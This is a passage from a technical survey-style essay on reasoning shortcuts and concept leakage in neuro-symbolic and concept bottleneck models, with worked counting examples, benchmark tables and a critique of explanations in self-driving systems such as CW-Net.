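Researchers call such models neuro-symbolic because they combine a neural network with explicit rules. The network turns the image into values for the named concepts, and the rules turn those values into an action, so the concepts do produce the decision. But Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) show in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that every decision can be right even when the concepts mean something other than their names. They call this a reasoning shortcut, which they define as a set of learned concepts that fits the training decisions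 as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system they tested, shows why training allows this. It adds up the probabilities of all the concept values that lead to an action:

p(stop | image) = p(red light only) + p(pedestrian only) + p(both).

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing at a green light. If the network gives "pedestrian only" a probability of 0.95, the car stops with probability 0.95. If it gives "red light only" 0.95 instead, the probability of stopping is the same, and so is the loss.

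A reasoning shortcut differs from the mistake of detecting brake lights instead of red traffic lights. That mistake depends on the two cues appearing together, so images that show one without the other would expose it. A reasoning shortcut can survive even if the training data contain every combination of concepts, because the rules don't distinguish between the two concepts.

### Counting the shortcuts

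The example rule is "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, otherwise go". Each scene is written as two digits, the first for a red light and the second for a pedestrian, and the network assigns each scene a code of the same form. The table shows which codes give the right action, and which of them remain if people also label red lights.

| True scene | Right action | Codes that give it | Codes left after labelling "red light" |
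|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (neither) | Go | 00 | 00 |
| 10 (red light) | Stop | 10, 01, 11 | 10, 11 |
| 01 (pedestrian) | Stop | 10, 01, 11 | 01 |
| 11 (both) | Stop | 10, 01, 11 | 10, 11 |

With action labels only, the network can assign a code to each scene independently, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments always give the right action, and all but the intended one are shortcuts.

If different scenes must have different codes, the first "stop" scene can have any of three codes, the next either of the remaining two, and the last only one, which makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 assignments. If people instead label red lights in every scene, the first digit must be correct. The pedestrian scene must then be 01, because 00 would make the car go, and there are 1 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 assignments. Labelling both concepts fixes both digits and leaves only the intended assignment.

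Marconato and colleagues' theorem gives the general count. Let *g* be a true scene, α an assignment of codes to scenes, and β the rule that turns a code into an action. The number of assignments that fit the training data perfectly is

Σ over all α of **1**{β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every scene *g* in training}.

The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the formula counts the assignments that give the right action in every training scene. Of the 4⁴ = 256 possible assignments, 27 meet this condition.

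The theorem assumes that each image determines its true concepts, which rules out cases like a pedestrian hidden behind a van. It also assumes that the rules give exactly one right answer for each combination of concepts. The analysis further assumes that the model has the right list of concepts and that its training reflects the true distribution of scenes rather than a limited sample, so more data of the same kind would not reduce the count.

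The count covers only models that always give a scene the same code. A model can also split its probability between codes, and if at least two assignments are perfect, there are infinitely many such mixtures.

The number of perfect assignments grows rapidly with longer rules. If the car must also stop for cyclists, seven of the eight possible codes lead to "stop", and there are 7⁷ = 823,543 perfect assignments. The number also grows when the training data lack some scenes. If the data for the original rule never show a red light and a pedestrian together, that scene can have any of the four codes, and the count rises from 27 to 36.

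These numbers are not probabilities, because training may favour some assignments over others. The intended one could be easier to learn, since red lights look like each other and different from people.

### When the rule changes

Marconato and colleagues imagine a car that has learned to classify pedestrians as red lights. It stops for both, so it drives correctly. Its developers then reuse its learned concepts in an autonomous ambulance, which is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the network outputs "red light" and the ambulance drives on.

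In the worked example, the ambulance needs the second digit to be 1 whenever a pedestrian is present. Of the 27 assignments, 12 satisfy this. The other 15 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one scene, although all 27 are perfect under the original rule.

The shortcut also misleads people before any rule changes. The car's display would say "red light" when it stopped for a pedestrian. If someone overwrote that concept with "no red light", the car would drive on, but changing the color of a real traffic light in the scene would not affect its decision. The explanation therefore identifies the part of the calculation that controls the decision but mislabels what that part detects.

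The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) points out that shortcuts do no harm if people only want accurate decisions that obey the rules. Shortcuts matter when someone reads the concepts as explanations or uses them for another task.

### Do trained models take shortcuts?

Training may not find a shortcut even when one fits the data perfectly, so in the 2023 paper Marconato and colleagues checked how often models learned one. They used small tasks where the training data covered every combination. For the task of deciding whether an odd number of three concepts were true, they trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model until they had 30 nearly perfect ones of each kind, and every one had learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, between 83 and 100 per cent had. No shortcuts remained in either task once the models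 had to process each concept separately.

Separate processing did not help when the data were incomplete. In another test, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each with two even or two odd digits. One kind of model had an F1 score of 0.993 on the sums but 0.002 on the digits. In a further experiment with only a few digit pairs, models scored about zero on the digits when they learned addition alone, and at least 0.983 when they had to give both the sum and the product.

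They then gave DeepProbLog the BDD-OIA street images, along with rules connecting the 21 human reasons to the four actions. For example, a green light, following traffic or a clear road means the car may go forward. The table gives average F1 scores. The entropy penalty encourages the model to use each concept's values equally often.

| Model | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, with action labels only | 0.714 | 0.394 |
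| The same, with an entropy penalty | 0.721 | 0.481 |
| The same, with concept labels | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| The same, with both | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| Concepts learned only from labels, then rules | 0.648 | 0.603 |
| Sawada and Nakamura's model | 0.708 | 0.621 |

Sawada and Nakamura's model scores higher on reasons in this table than in their own paper, so the averages are probably calculated differently. Comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons across papers.

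The low concept score seems to come mostly from training without concept labels rather than from the concepts being hard to see, since the same system reached 0.605 with labels. For some actions, DeepProbLog also gave every combination of true concepts the same code, as we would expect if the network had learned which action to take and then picked any code that led to it.

Concept labels made the model's decisions slightly worse (the action score fell from 0.714 to 0.682) and did not fix its concepts for left turns. Marconato and colleagues blame the left-turn failure on the labels, because annotators had often marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent. Human labels can correct a model's concepts only where the labels are right.

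### Testing the ambulance

BDD-OIA has no ambulance scenes. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* introduces rsbench, a set of tasks that includes computer-generated street scenes with the same actions and reasons as BDD-OIA. The researchers trained five kinds of model under the usual rules, then tested them under rules that allow a vehicle to cross red lights in an emergency.

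| Model | Actions, usual rules | Concepts | Actions, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The first two rows are the most informative because both models contain explicit rules, which the researchers could change while keeping the learned concepts. Poor concepts are therefore the most likely reason for the drop. An ordinary network has no explicit rules to replace, and might do badly under new rules even if it recognised every pedestrian. The bottleneck had labels for some important concepts in about 700 images, but its concept score was only 0.61.

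rsbench also measures concept collapse, which is 1 minus the share of possible codes that the model uses. If a model uses two codes for the four scenes in the worked example, its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. DeepProbLog scored 0.86 on the street scenes. A low score doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a model that simply swaps "red light" and "pedestrian" still uses all four codes.

Another rsbench tool, countrss, counts shortcuts before training. It writes the theorem's condition as a logical formula and uses existing software to count the solutions, approximately if the task is large. For a rule that requires an odd number of three concepts to be true, it found 24 solutions with complete data and 192 with a single training example. It can't handle BDD-OIA, so it can't count the shortcuts that the real driving task allows.

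### A few labelled examples per concept

Labelling every concept in every image is expensive. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, try to get the same benefit from a few examples. Their prototypes differ from InAction's because they come from labelled images. The network turns each example of a concept into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists is the concept's prototype. A new image gets a probability for each concept according to its squared distance from the prototypes. If the squared distances to two competing prototypes are 1 and 3, the nearer one gets

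e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) ≈ 0.88.

During training, the rules can still change the numbers that represent an image, but the pull towards each prototype depends on how close the image already is to it. This makes it harder for training to teach the model to label an image as a "red light" when it looks like the labelled pedestrians.

With one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's concept score on the even-and-odd task rose from 0.04 to 0.96. On a task with coloured shapes, it rose from 0.25 to 0.94, but ordinary pretraining on the labelled images and altered copies of them reached 0.91. The method also needs examples of nearly every concept. In the shapes task, leaving out the examples for one concept lowered the score to 0.65, and leaving them out for two lowered it to 0.42.

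The results on real streets were much weaker. With 126 fully labelled images, the concept score on BDD-OIA was 0.16, with a reported spread of ±0.15, compared with 0.08 without prototypes. A model with a concept score that low can't give reliable reasons, although Andolfi and Giunchiglia count the result as a success because the score doubled and collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35. Their score without prototypes is far below the 0.394 that Marconato and colleagues reported for DeepProbLog, so the two experiments must differ in some way that makes their scores hard to compare.

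They also varied the number of images without concept labels. As they added more, the standard model's concepts got much worse, while the prototype model's stayed about as good. Training on the extra images rewarded correct actions, which the standard model could produce using the wrong concepts.

### When the rules are learned too

Most joint models have no written traffic rules. Sawada and Nakamura's model, for instance, also learns how concepts lead to actions. The concepts and the rules can then both be wrong in ways that cancel out. Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut. A model could choose every action correctly while using its first concept to mean "there is some reason to stop", ignoring the second, and following the learned rule "stop if the first concept is true".

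The worked example shows how much room this adds. A rule now has to say "stop" or "go" for each of the four codes. If it says "stop" for *s* of them, the three stop scenes can each have any of those *s* codes and the go scene can have any of the other 4 − *s*:

| Codes that mean "stop" | Possible rules | Assignments per rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1³ × 3 = 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 2³ × 2 = 16 | 96 |
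| 3 | 4 | 3³ × 1 = 27 | 108 |

There are 216 perfect combinations of concepts and rules, eight times as many as with the rule fixed. Eight of the 216 are the intended solution if we ignore which concept comes first and whether 1 means "present" or "absent". These differences don't matter if the concepts have no names during training, because people can name them afterwards. Naming can't fix the other 208, because in those the two concepts don't separately record the red light and the pedestrian.

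The survey describes a 2025 result by Bortolotti and colleagues on identifiability, the question of when correct decisions guarantee correct concepts. Suppose the count leaves only the intended solution, and splitting probability between two codes with different actions always makes the model less certain of its action. Then any model that fits the decisions perfectly must have learned the intended concepts, so mixtures of codes cannot produce unintended ones either. An equivalent result holds for learned rules.

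Getting the count that low is harder when the rules are learned. Even perfect concept labels may not be enough. If no training image shows a red light and a pedestrian together, nothing determines the action for that combination, and a model that labels both correctly could still have the rule "go when both are present".

Explanation supervision therefore only partly protects a joint model. In Sawada and Nakamura's model, human labels help fix the meaning of 21 concepts, but not of the nine unlabelled concepts or the weights. In Xu and colleagues' model, the labels may give the reasons the right meanings, but the actions don't depend on the stated reasons, so the theorem can't show that those reasons produced the actions.

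### What the remedies cost

The same small example, with the rule fixed and all four scenes in the training data, shows what each remedy could achieve.

| Remedy | What it needs | Perfect assignments left | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label both concepts | Labels for every combination | 1 | Expensive, and only as good as the labels |
| Label one concept | Labels for red lights | 4 | Pedestrians can still go undetected at red lights |
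| Add the emergency rule as a second task | Correct actions for emergencies | 4 | Useful extra tasks are hard to find |
| Rebuild the image from the concepts | A second network | 6 | Very hard for real street images |
| Process each concept separately | A way to isolate each object | 1 | Object detectors make mistakes |
| Prototypes | A few examples of each concept | 1, if the examples represent well-separated groups | Weak results on BDD-OIA |
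| Entropy penalty | No extra labels | No proven reduction | May spread probability over wrong concepts |

Processing the concepts separately works here because the empty scene forces both detectors to output 0 when their object is absent. A red light alone must then turn on the "red light" detector, and a pedestrian alone must turn on the other. But on a real street, one first has to find the part of the image that contains the traffic light, which requires much of the knowledge the model was supposed to learn.

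Vision-language models could supply cheap concept labels, but according to the survey they sometimes get basic visual concepts wrong. The survey also reports that neither concept labels nor prototypes prevent all shortcuts on BDD-OIA. Combining methods can help. On the even-and-odd digits, DeepProbLog's concept score stayed near zero with either labels for some of the digits or the entropy penalty alone, but rose to 0.880 with both.

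A model that still has shortcuts can at least show which of its concepts are doubtful. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train several concept networks and reward them for finding different solutions. One network may label both red lights and pedestrians "red light", while another labels both "pedestrian". For either input, averaging the networks' predictions gives each label a probability of 0.5. Green lights still get a high probability because the networks agree on them. The method needs no concept annotations, and the decisions stay correct because each network's concepts lead to the right action.

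A single network can't always represent this uncertainty. Suppose it treats the concepts as independent and gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each. It then gives "neither" a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so "go" gets a 25 per cent probability in a scene where the car should stop. The ensemble avoids this because no member outputs "neither" there. According to the survey, five to ten networks are enough in practice, and a newer method achieves a similar effect with one network that fills in the concepts step by step.

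The uncertainty can also save money, since developers can ask annotators to label only the doubtful concepts. But the networks can agree on a wrong concept if they have all learned the same shortcut. The display would then show "red light" with high confidence for a pedestrian.

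## Does deciding only from named concepts solve the problem?

Written traffic rules force a decision to depend on named concepts. A concept bottleneck does too, but the model learns how concepts lead to decisions instead of following written rules. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* how to turn almost any modern neural network into a concept bottleneck model. Sawada and Nakamura added their unlabelled concepts to this kind of model.

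Their main example is grading arthritis from knee x-rays. One network, *g*, turns the x-ray *x* into ten values, such as how narrow the joint space is and whether there are bone spurs. A second network, *f*, turns those ten values into a grade, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite the bone spur value and *f* will recompute the grade.

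### Three ways to train a bottleneck

The two networks can learn separately, one after the other, or together. Koh and colleagues compared the three approaches on the x-rays and on the bird photographs that Hendricks and colleagues had used. The x-ray error is the root mean square error on grades from 0 to 3, and the bird error is the share of photographs whose species the model got wrong.

| Scheme | How *g* and *f* learn | X-ray error | Bird error |
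|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | *g* learns from human concept labels, and *f* learns from the same labels instead of *g*'s outputs | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential | *g* learns from human concept labels, then *f* learns from *g*'s outputs | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint | Both learn at once, from the error on the decision plus λ times the error on the concepts | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.441 | 0.175 |

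The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays and reduced it by a few percentage points on the birds. It also made the bird model less dependent on one misleading cue, the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species 62.7 per cent of the time, and the joint bottleneck 48.2 per cent. Many species share a feature like black wings, so that feature appears against many backgrounds in training and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

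The main attraction of deciding only from named concepts is that correcting a concept should correct the decision. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the x-ray concepts with their true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent scheme did best, as expected, because its *f* had learned from true values. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the concepts with their true values made the grades slightly worse.

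### What the decimals can carry

A bottleneck blocks other routes from the image only if the concept values contain nothing except the concepts. Suppose a car may turn right at a red light when the right lane is clear. The list of concepts includes "the traffic light is red" but has no entry for a van in the right lane, and half the red-light scenes contain one. The network could learn to give the red light a score of 0.9 when there is a van and 0.6 when the lane is clear. The display rounds both scores to "yes", and both answers are correct. Now suppose the decision layer computes

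score for "turn right" = 10 × (0.75 − red-light score).

With the van, this gives −1.5, or a probability of 0.18. With a clear lane, it gives 1.5, or a probability of 0.82. The car does the right thing in both scenes, but it displays the same reason each time, and that reason does not include the van. This is called leakage, where a concept's value carries information that helps the decision but is not part of the concept's meaning.

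Joint training can favor this leakage. If the red-light score were a perfect 1 in every scene, the concept error would be zero, but the decision layer could do no better than chance on the turn, giving a decision error of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 per scene. With scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the concept error averages 0.31 and the decision error is 0.20. At λ = 1 the total is 0.51, so the leaky network has the lower loss. A larger λ may not help much, because scores of 0.99 and 0.97 could carry the same information with an average concept error of only 0.02, provided the decision layer had larger weights.

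Leakage also explains how setting a concept to its true value can make the decision worse. If a passenger confirms the red light by setting its value to 1, the score for turning right becomes −2.5 and the car waits even though the lane is empty. Something similar probably happened in Koh and colleagues' model with λ = 0.01, whose concept values they found matched the true concepts poorly.

### Early evidence of leakage

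Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, exposed the problem by shrinking the x-ray bottleneck to a single concept. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, while the joint bottleneck's error was between 0.44 and 0.50. For one concept, the error was 0.80 using the true value but 0.44 using the joint model, almost as low as the joint model's 0.42 with all ten concepts. The bottleneck's single number was supposed to describe one feature of the knee, but it must also have contained a great deal of other information about the grade.

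They also made heat maps of what each bird concept responded to. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg, even in independently trained models. This is weaker evidence because they acknowledge that such maps may not suit bottleneck models.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found leakage in sequential training too, even though *g* never learns anything about the decision. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment. A model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". The researchers then removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so the right answer to both was always no. Accuracy should have been about 50 per cent, but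 it was about 69. A 9 looks a little more like a 4 than a 5 does, and the concept scores reflect such small differences, so they preserve some information about the digit's shape.

When Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test, accuracy was 67.3 per cent with the decimals and 50.5 per cent after rounding each score to yes or no. They consider rounding enough to eliminate leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues doubted this and warned that leakage may occur whatever form the concepts take. For example, with a list of 21 yes-or-no concepts, a jointly trained network could signal the van through a false "yes" on some rarely used concept.

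Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty. In one of Lockhart and colleagues' artificial datasets, the right answer depended on whether the concept was ambiguous, and rounding cut accuracy from 99.7 to 51.9 per cent. As a compromise, they ran the network many times with random parts switched off, rounded each result and averaged the rounded results. This brought accuracy back up to 95.2 per cent, while the odd-or-even model stayed at chance.

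### Measuring leakage

In the x-ray test, leakage showed up as a gap between what the learned concept and the true concept could predict. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, turned this gap into a measure for a whole bottleneck. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the right decision, starting with the least relevant. For the first concept, then the first two, and so on, they train two simple classifiers to predict the decision, one from the true values and one from the model's values. The gap for the first ℓ concepts is

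gap(ℓ) = F1 from learned values − F1 from true values,

and the leakage score is

LEAK = Σ max(gap(ℓ), 0) / Σ (1 − F1 from true values),

where both sums run over every ℓ. The least relevant concepts should be almost useless on their own, so a classifier that does well with them must be using leaked information. Suppose there are three concepts, the true values give F1 scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, and the learned values give 0.80, 0.85 and 0.88. The gaps are 0.30, 0.25 and −0.02, and the negative one counts as zero. The score is 0.55 / (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.10) = 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

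Debole and colleagues tested what happens when a vision-language model, rather than people, supplies the concept labels. They used three tasks: spotting a red pill shape in computer-generated scenes, predicting a celebrity's recorded gender from 39 other facial attributes, and naming bird species.

| Source of the concept labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
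| LLaVA, asked whether each concept is present | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| CLIP similarity, used to train *g* | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| CLIP similarity, used directly as concept values | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

On the faces, every model had an F1 score of at least 0.95 for the decision. But the score for concept accuracy was 0.75 with the dataset's labels and only 0.32 to 0.51 with labels from the vision-language models, a difference that the decision scores alone would not reveal.

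Low leakage does not guarantee good concepts, though. On the shapes, the LLaVA and Grounding DINO versions leaked little, but their decisions were close to guesswork because their concepts carried hardly any useful information. The measure can also miss leakage, since its simple classifiers may fail to decode information the network stored in a complicated way.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the way these models learn. Training requires each value to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. In the worst case, a single value could encode the entire image and still predict its concept without error. They credit a 2022 paper by Havasi and colleagues with the point that leakage arises when the listed concepts don't fully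 determine the right answer, as is usual outside the laboratory. Havasi and colleagues had also tried deciding from rounded concept values.

Almudévar and colleagues add a third term to the loss, which penalises any part of a value that can't be predicted from the concept's label. For a yes-or-no concept, the term pulls the raw value (before conversion to a probability) towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. In the van example, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 correspond to raw values of 2.2 and 0.4. Their squared distances from 3 are about 0.6 and 6.7, so the loss now heavily penalises keeping them apart. The model also adds random noise to each value, which obscures very small differences.

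To test this, they left some features off the concept list and measured how much the model's values reduced uncertainty about those features, beyond what the true concepts revealed. In computer-generated scenes where the task was to name an object's shape, the reduction for the omitted wall and floor colours was 45.5 per cent in an ordinary network, 18.1 per cent in a standard bottleneck and zero with the strongest penalty. The standard bottleneck even retained information about the object's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task.

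Accuracy on the shapes fell from 100 to 30.1 per cent under that penalty. Almudévar and colleagues don't see the fall as a defect, because the listed concepts contained little information about shape and the earlier accuracy had come from other information. The best argument against leakage may be that it hides such gaps in the concept list. A car with a strict bottleneck and no concept for vans would make visible mistakes at right turns, and its developers would learn that the list was too short.

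The remedy works less well on photographs. On the bird photographs, the penalty reduced the measure only from 3.8 to 2.4 per cent, while accuracy fell from 77.6 to 73.5 per cent. The penalty did make corrections more reliable, whereas in a standard bottleneck, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. With a related penalty, accuracy rose with each group of concepts corrected, but jointly trained models without it got worse partway through.

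### Penalising leakage in the loss

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise leakage into the decision directly. Their model, f-CBM, sorts news articles by topic from the text and a photograph. For each concept, they measure

leakage = max(0, [I(learned value; topic) − I(true value; topic)] / H(topic)).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and H is the total uncertainty about the topic. With four equally common topics, H is 2 bits. If the true concept provides 0.5 bits about the topic and the learned value provides 1.3, the leakage is 0.8/2 = 0.4. The training penalty squares this difference, so it also penalises learned values that carry too little information. The method also lets each concept affect the decision along a curve instead of a straight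 line, so the network has less need to encode extra information in the values.

Early in training, the concept "athletic performance" had different values for articles on food, music and technology, although it should hardly distinguish between them. By the end of training, these differences had almost disappeared. The finished model's average leakage was 0.005, compared with 0.027 for an independently trained bottleneck and nearly 0.4 for two other jointly trained designs. It classified 97.7 per cent of the articles correctly, slightly below the 98.5 per cent of a network without concepts.

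Moreau and colleagues then replaced concept values with the true ones, one after another. Only f-CBM kept improving. The independent bottleneck improved at first and then got slightly worse. Of the two leaky designs, one hardly changed and the other got worse.

The task favoured f-CBM because it had 195 concepts for only four topics. On 15 bird species, with 112 concepts, f-CBM's accuracy was 79.3 per cent, against 91.3 per cent for the network without concepts. Other models had generated the "true" concept values for the articles, so a correction moved f-CBM towards those models' outputs, which were not necessarily correct. The penalty also compares amounts of information, so a concept's value could contain the right amount about the wrong thing.

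### A concept can be wrong without leaking

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish leakage from unfaithful concepts. They call a concept faithful if its values match the true concept on the images the model will be used on, which is a narrower sense of the word than the one applied to stated reasons. Either fault can occur without the other. A red-light detector trained on close-up photographs might miss distant lights without carrying any extra information, while the detector that outputs 0.9 and 0.6 recognises every red light but still leaks.

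They study bottlenecks that developers add to a finished network, and show that the accuracy of the decisions reveals little about the concepts. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, concepts with real names did only slightly better than the same number of meaningless random combinations of the network's features. This is because the next layer can recover the features from the combinations. If a network has features *a* and *b*, and two random combinations are *a* + 2*b* and 3*a* − *b*, the next layer can solve for *a* and *b* and decide as it did before. When features tend to vary together, fewer concepts than features are enough.

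Schmalwasser and colleagues tested for such cases by replacing the learned decision layer with the correct rule for getting from true concepts to answers. If the concepts match their names, the model should still work. On computer-generated images of coloured shapes, a bottleneck with Grounding DINO's labels classified every image correctly with its own decision layer but only 4 per cent with the correct rule, barely better than guessing. With CLIP's labels, accuracy fell from 99 to 54 per cent.

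Random errors in the labels did much less damage. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the true labels at random, the correct rule still scored 98 per cent, because such errors average out during training. Consistent errors, such as when a labelling model marks a boat wherever it detects water, do not average out.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage, arguing that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, and gives an example of how much accuracy a strict model can lose. An independently trained bottleneck with only 22 of the 112 bird concepts identified 47.6 per cent of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled values identified 73.3 per cent. It recognised the named concepts almost equally well, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the strict model with all 22 concepts corrected.

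Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model keeps the information missing from the concept list and also keeps each concept's own information in the part that a correction changes. In the van example, a model with benign leakage would store the van in a separate value, so confirming the red light would not change that value. To encourage this, he includes in the loss the model's error when all its labelled concepts are set to their true values. He agrees that without such training some leaky models hardly respond to corrections.

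He also compares which inputs the decision layer weights most heavily. For each species, the leaky model and the strict one shared an average of 4.31 of their top five inputs, about as many as two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.45). When the leaky model was trained without the extra loss, it shared only 2.01 with the strict one. He infers that the leaky model trained with the extra loss uses the concepts much as the strict one does.

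That inference goes a little too far. Five large weights can coexist with 500 small ones that together change the decision, and the 26-point gain in accuracy almost certainly came from information outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list even a strict model can't fully explain its predictions. This seems true of explaining why a bird belongs to its species, but a strict model's concept values do explain why the model gave its answer, even if the answer is wrong. The leaky model is better at identifying birds and may well be better at driving, but its named concepts only partly explain its decisions.

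### A car that plans from concept scores

CW-Net applies the bottleneck to a real car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, started with a trained planner that proposes 146 possible paths, scores each for how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the highest-scoring one. They replaced the layer that produced the final score with a classifier for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", followed by a new layer that scores each path from the concept values alone. They trained the new parts to predict the concept labels and to choose the same path as the original planner, and left the rest unchanged.

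Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the path scores depend only on the concept values. In simulation, CW-Net's driving also differed from the original planner's by less than 1 per cent.

The team tested it in a car with a safety driver on closed courses. In one test the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no stopped vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place and the concept value rose by a similar amount, so the cone was not needed for the stop. The team did not overwrite the concept value to see whether the car would then drive on.

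In another test, the car stopped near a passenger pick-up zone, and the display indicated that it was too close to parked vehicles. It set off again after the driver moved it away from them. This test can't support the causal claim because, in the variant tested, the original planner drove and the concept classifier only ran alongside it.

In the third test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent, and the driver grew more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist and that separate safety rules had stopped the car. The display had given a useful warning about the planner, but it could not have explained why the car stopped.

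Kenny and colleagues then showed videos of the three situations to 120 people online and asked how far they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken explanation. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 3.37 among those who had seen CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 among those who had seen a generic statement about how the car learned. CW-Net's explanations clearly moved people away from the mistaken one, but in other cases a convincing false explanation might change people's minds just as much. In a fourth situation, the car braked for no visible reason while the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" was active. The researchers left this situation out because the cause turned out to be a fault in the part that proposes paths.

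Leakage is a more general threat to the causal claim. The concepts were often wrong, with a mean F1 score of 0.31 and a mean precision of 23 per cent. Yet the layer that ranks the paths was 94 to 95 per cent accurate, apparently at matching the original planner's choices. Kenny and colleagues argue that poor concept detection is still informative, because a planner's concept values will reveal that it can't tell red lights from green ones. That was roughly what happened with the cyclist. But their argument doesn't explain how the layer could choose so accurately using concepts that were so often wrong.

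The way CW-Net compares paths makes leakage likely. It computes a separate set of concept values for each of the 146 paths. In one of its two versions, seven of the ten concepts describe the surroundings, such as whether the car is near a stop sign or a pedestrian. The true answers for these concepts are the same for every path, so values that contained only those answers could not favour one path over another. The other three concepts, "slow", "stopped" and "fast", might differ between paths but don't distinguish a left bend from a right bend. Much of the information that selects the path is therefore probably in the decimals of the concept values.

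The concept values do cause the choice of path, so the claim of causal faithfulness is correct about the computation. But the label "approaching stopped vehicle" may not describe the information that value contained when the car braked. Kenny and colleagues report no measure of leakage. One could get a first idea of its extent by giving each of the seven scene concepts the same value for all 146 paths and counting how often the car still chose the same path as before.

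## How can faithfulness be tested in a model that decides and explains?

In a concept bottleneck, the decision is computed from the concept values. A joint model with two heads doesn't guarantee a connection between its decision and its stated reason, but researchers can test for one in several ways. The weakest tests compare the model's outputs with labels, and the strongest change the image or the network and measure the effect on the decision.

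### Do the decision and the reason agree?

The joint F1 score in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* is one of the stricter agreement measures. For each image, it compares the valid action-reason pairs the model outputs with those the annotators chose. Suppose the annotators chose "stop" with "traffic light" and "obstacle: person", and the model outputs "stop" with "traffic light" and "obstacle: car". One pair matches, one is a false positive and one is missing, so the image scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. If the model had output "move forward" with the same reasons, neither pair would be valid and the score would be 0.

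The researchers' model had an average F1 score of 0.487 on BDD-OIA, compared with 0.462 for an earlier model. They take the first figure to mean that their model made the correct decision for the correct reason in 48.73 per cent of cases. But an average of F1 scores isn't a share of images. Saying that the model decided "for" a reason also implies that the decision depended on that reason, which the score doesn't measure.

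Two heads can agree without either depending on the other, because they receive the same image and learned from the same annotators. They may also make more errors on the same kinds of image. Suppose half the images show night scenes, and each head is always right by day and right 60 per cent of the time at night, with unrelated night-time errors. Each head is then right on 80 per cent of images, and both are right on (1 + 0.6 × 0.6) / 2 = 68 per cent. That is four points more than the 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated across all images, because both heads are less accurate at night.

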